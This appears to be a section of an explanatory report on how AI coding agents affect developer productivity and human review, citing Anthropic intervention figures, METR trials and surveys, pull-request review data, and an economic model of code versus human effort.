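From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention and better results can therefore go together, but intervening less may not have improved the results, because the models were also getting better and would have needed less correction.

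Anthropic also advises against requiring people to approve every action, and thinks their ability to monitor the agent and intervene matters more. The company sells the agents, so it benefits when customers let them do more. But its argument doesn't depend on trusting agents completely, because a delegator can let an agent run freely on a separate copy of a project, then decide whether to use the result. A bad choice by the agent then only wastes time, provided the delegator finds it before using the program.

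### Whether AI saves time overall

An early experiment suggested that supervising AI could take longer than doing the work without it. From February to June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. They knew their large projects very well and accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so reviewing and rework probably used up the time saved on writing.

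That result is now out of date. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits. Both intervals for the change in time include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

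METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as making an interactive display of their data. Work that misses its purpose would also lower the value, but the survey can't separate the two causes. The answers may also be too high, since the developers in the first trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

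These results concern how long work takes. A task counts as finished when the developer decides it is, so a gap the developer didn't notice makes the task look quicker.

### More code for the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. The gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. The difference may be partly because older projects tend to contain more unwritten requirements, but the newer projects also used more modern technology.

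The company wrote code faster than people could read it. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that about four times as many pull requests as before went through without a written human comment, and about nine times as many without any human review.

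Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These results are weaker evidence about divergence from intent, because people reverse a change after they find a problem with it, and fewer people were looking. A misread requirement could also take months to cause trouble.

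Public AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from people who run many agents at once. Habit explains some of this gap, because people reviewed only about 50% of the second group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

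Counts of code are an even less direct measure. Kwa (2026) notes that people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, and estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output. The estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. That assumption would fail if agents often built the wrong thing, and the count of merged code wouldn't show this.

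Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. They combined records of AI use with the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but increased the number of projects people worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

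They explain the shrinking gains by human work that AI hasn't replaced, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for this human effort. The formula below illustrates this, with code and human effort both starting at 1 and counting equally:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

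In this illustration, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A delegator who wants much more finished software therefore has to speed up the human work or do less of it. Dropping reviews would reduce the human work, but it would also let more divergence from intent through.

Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the lost gain came from correcting misread requirements, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months after release did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. An app can also do exactly what the person who delegated it intended and still attract no users.
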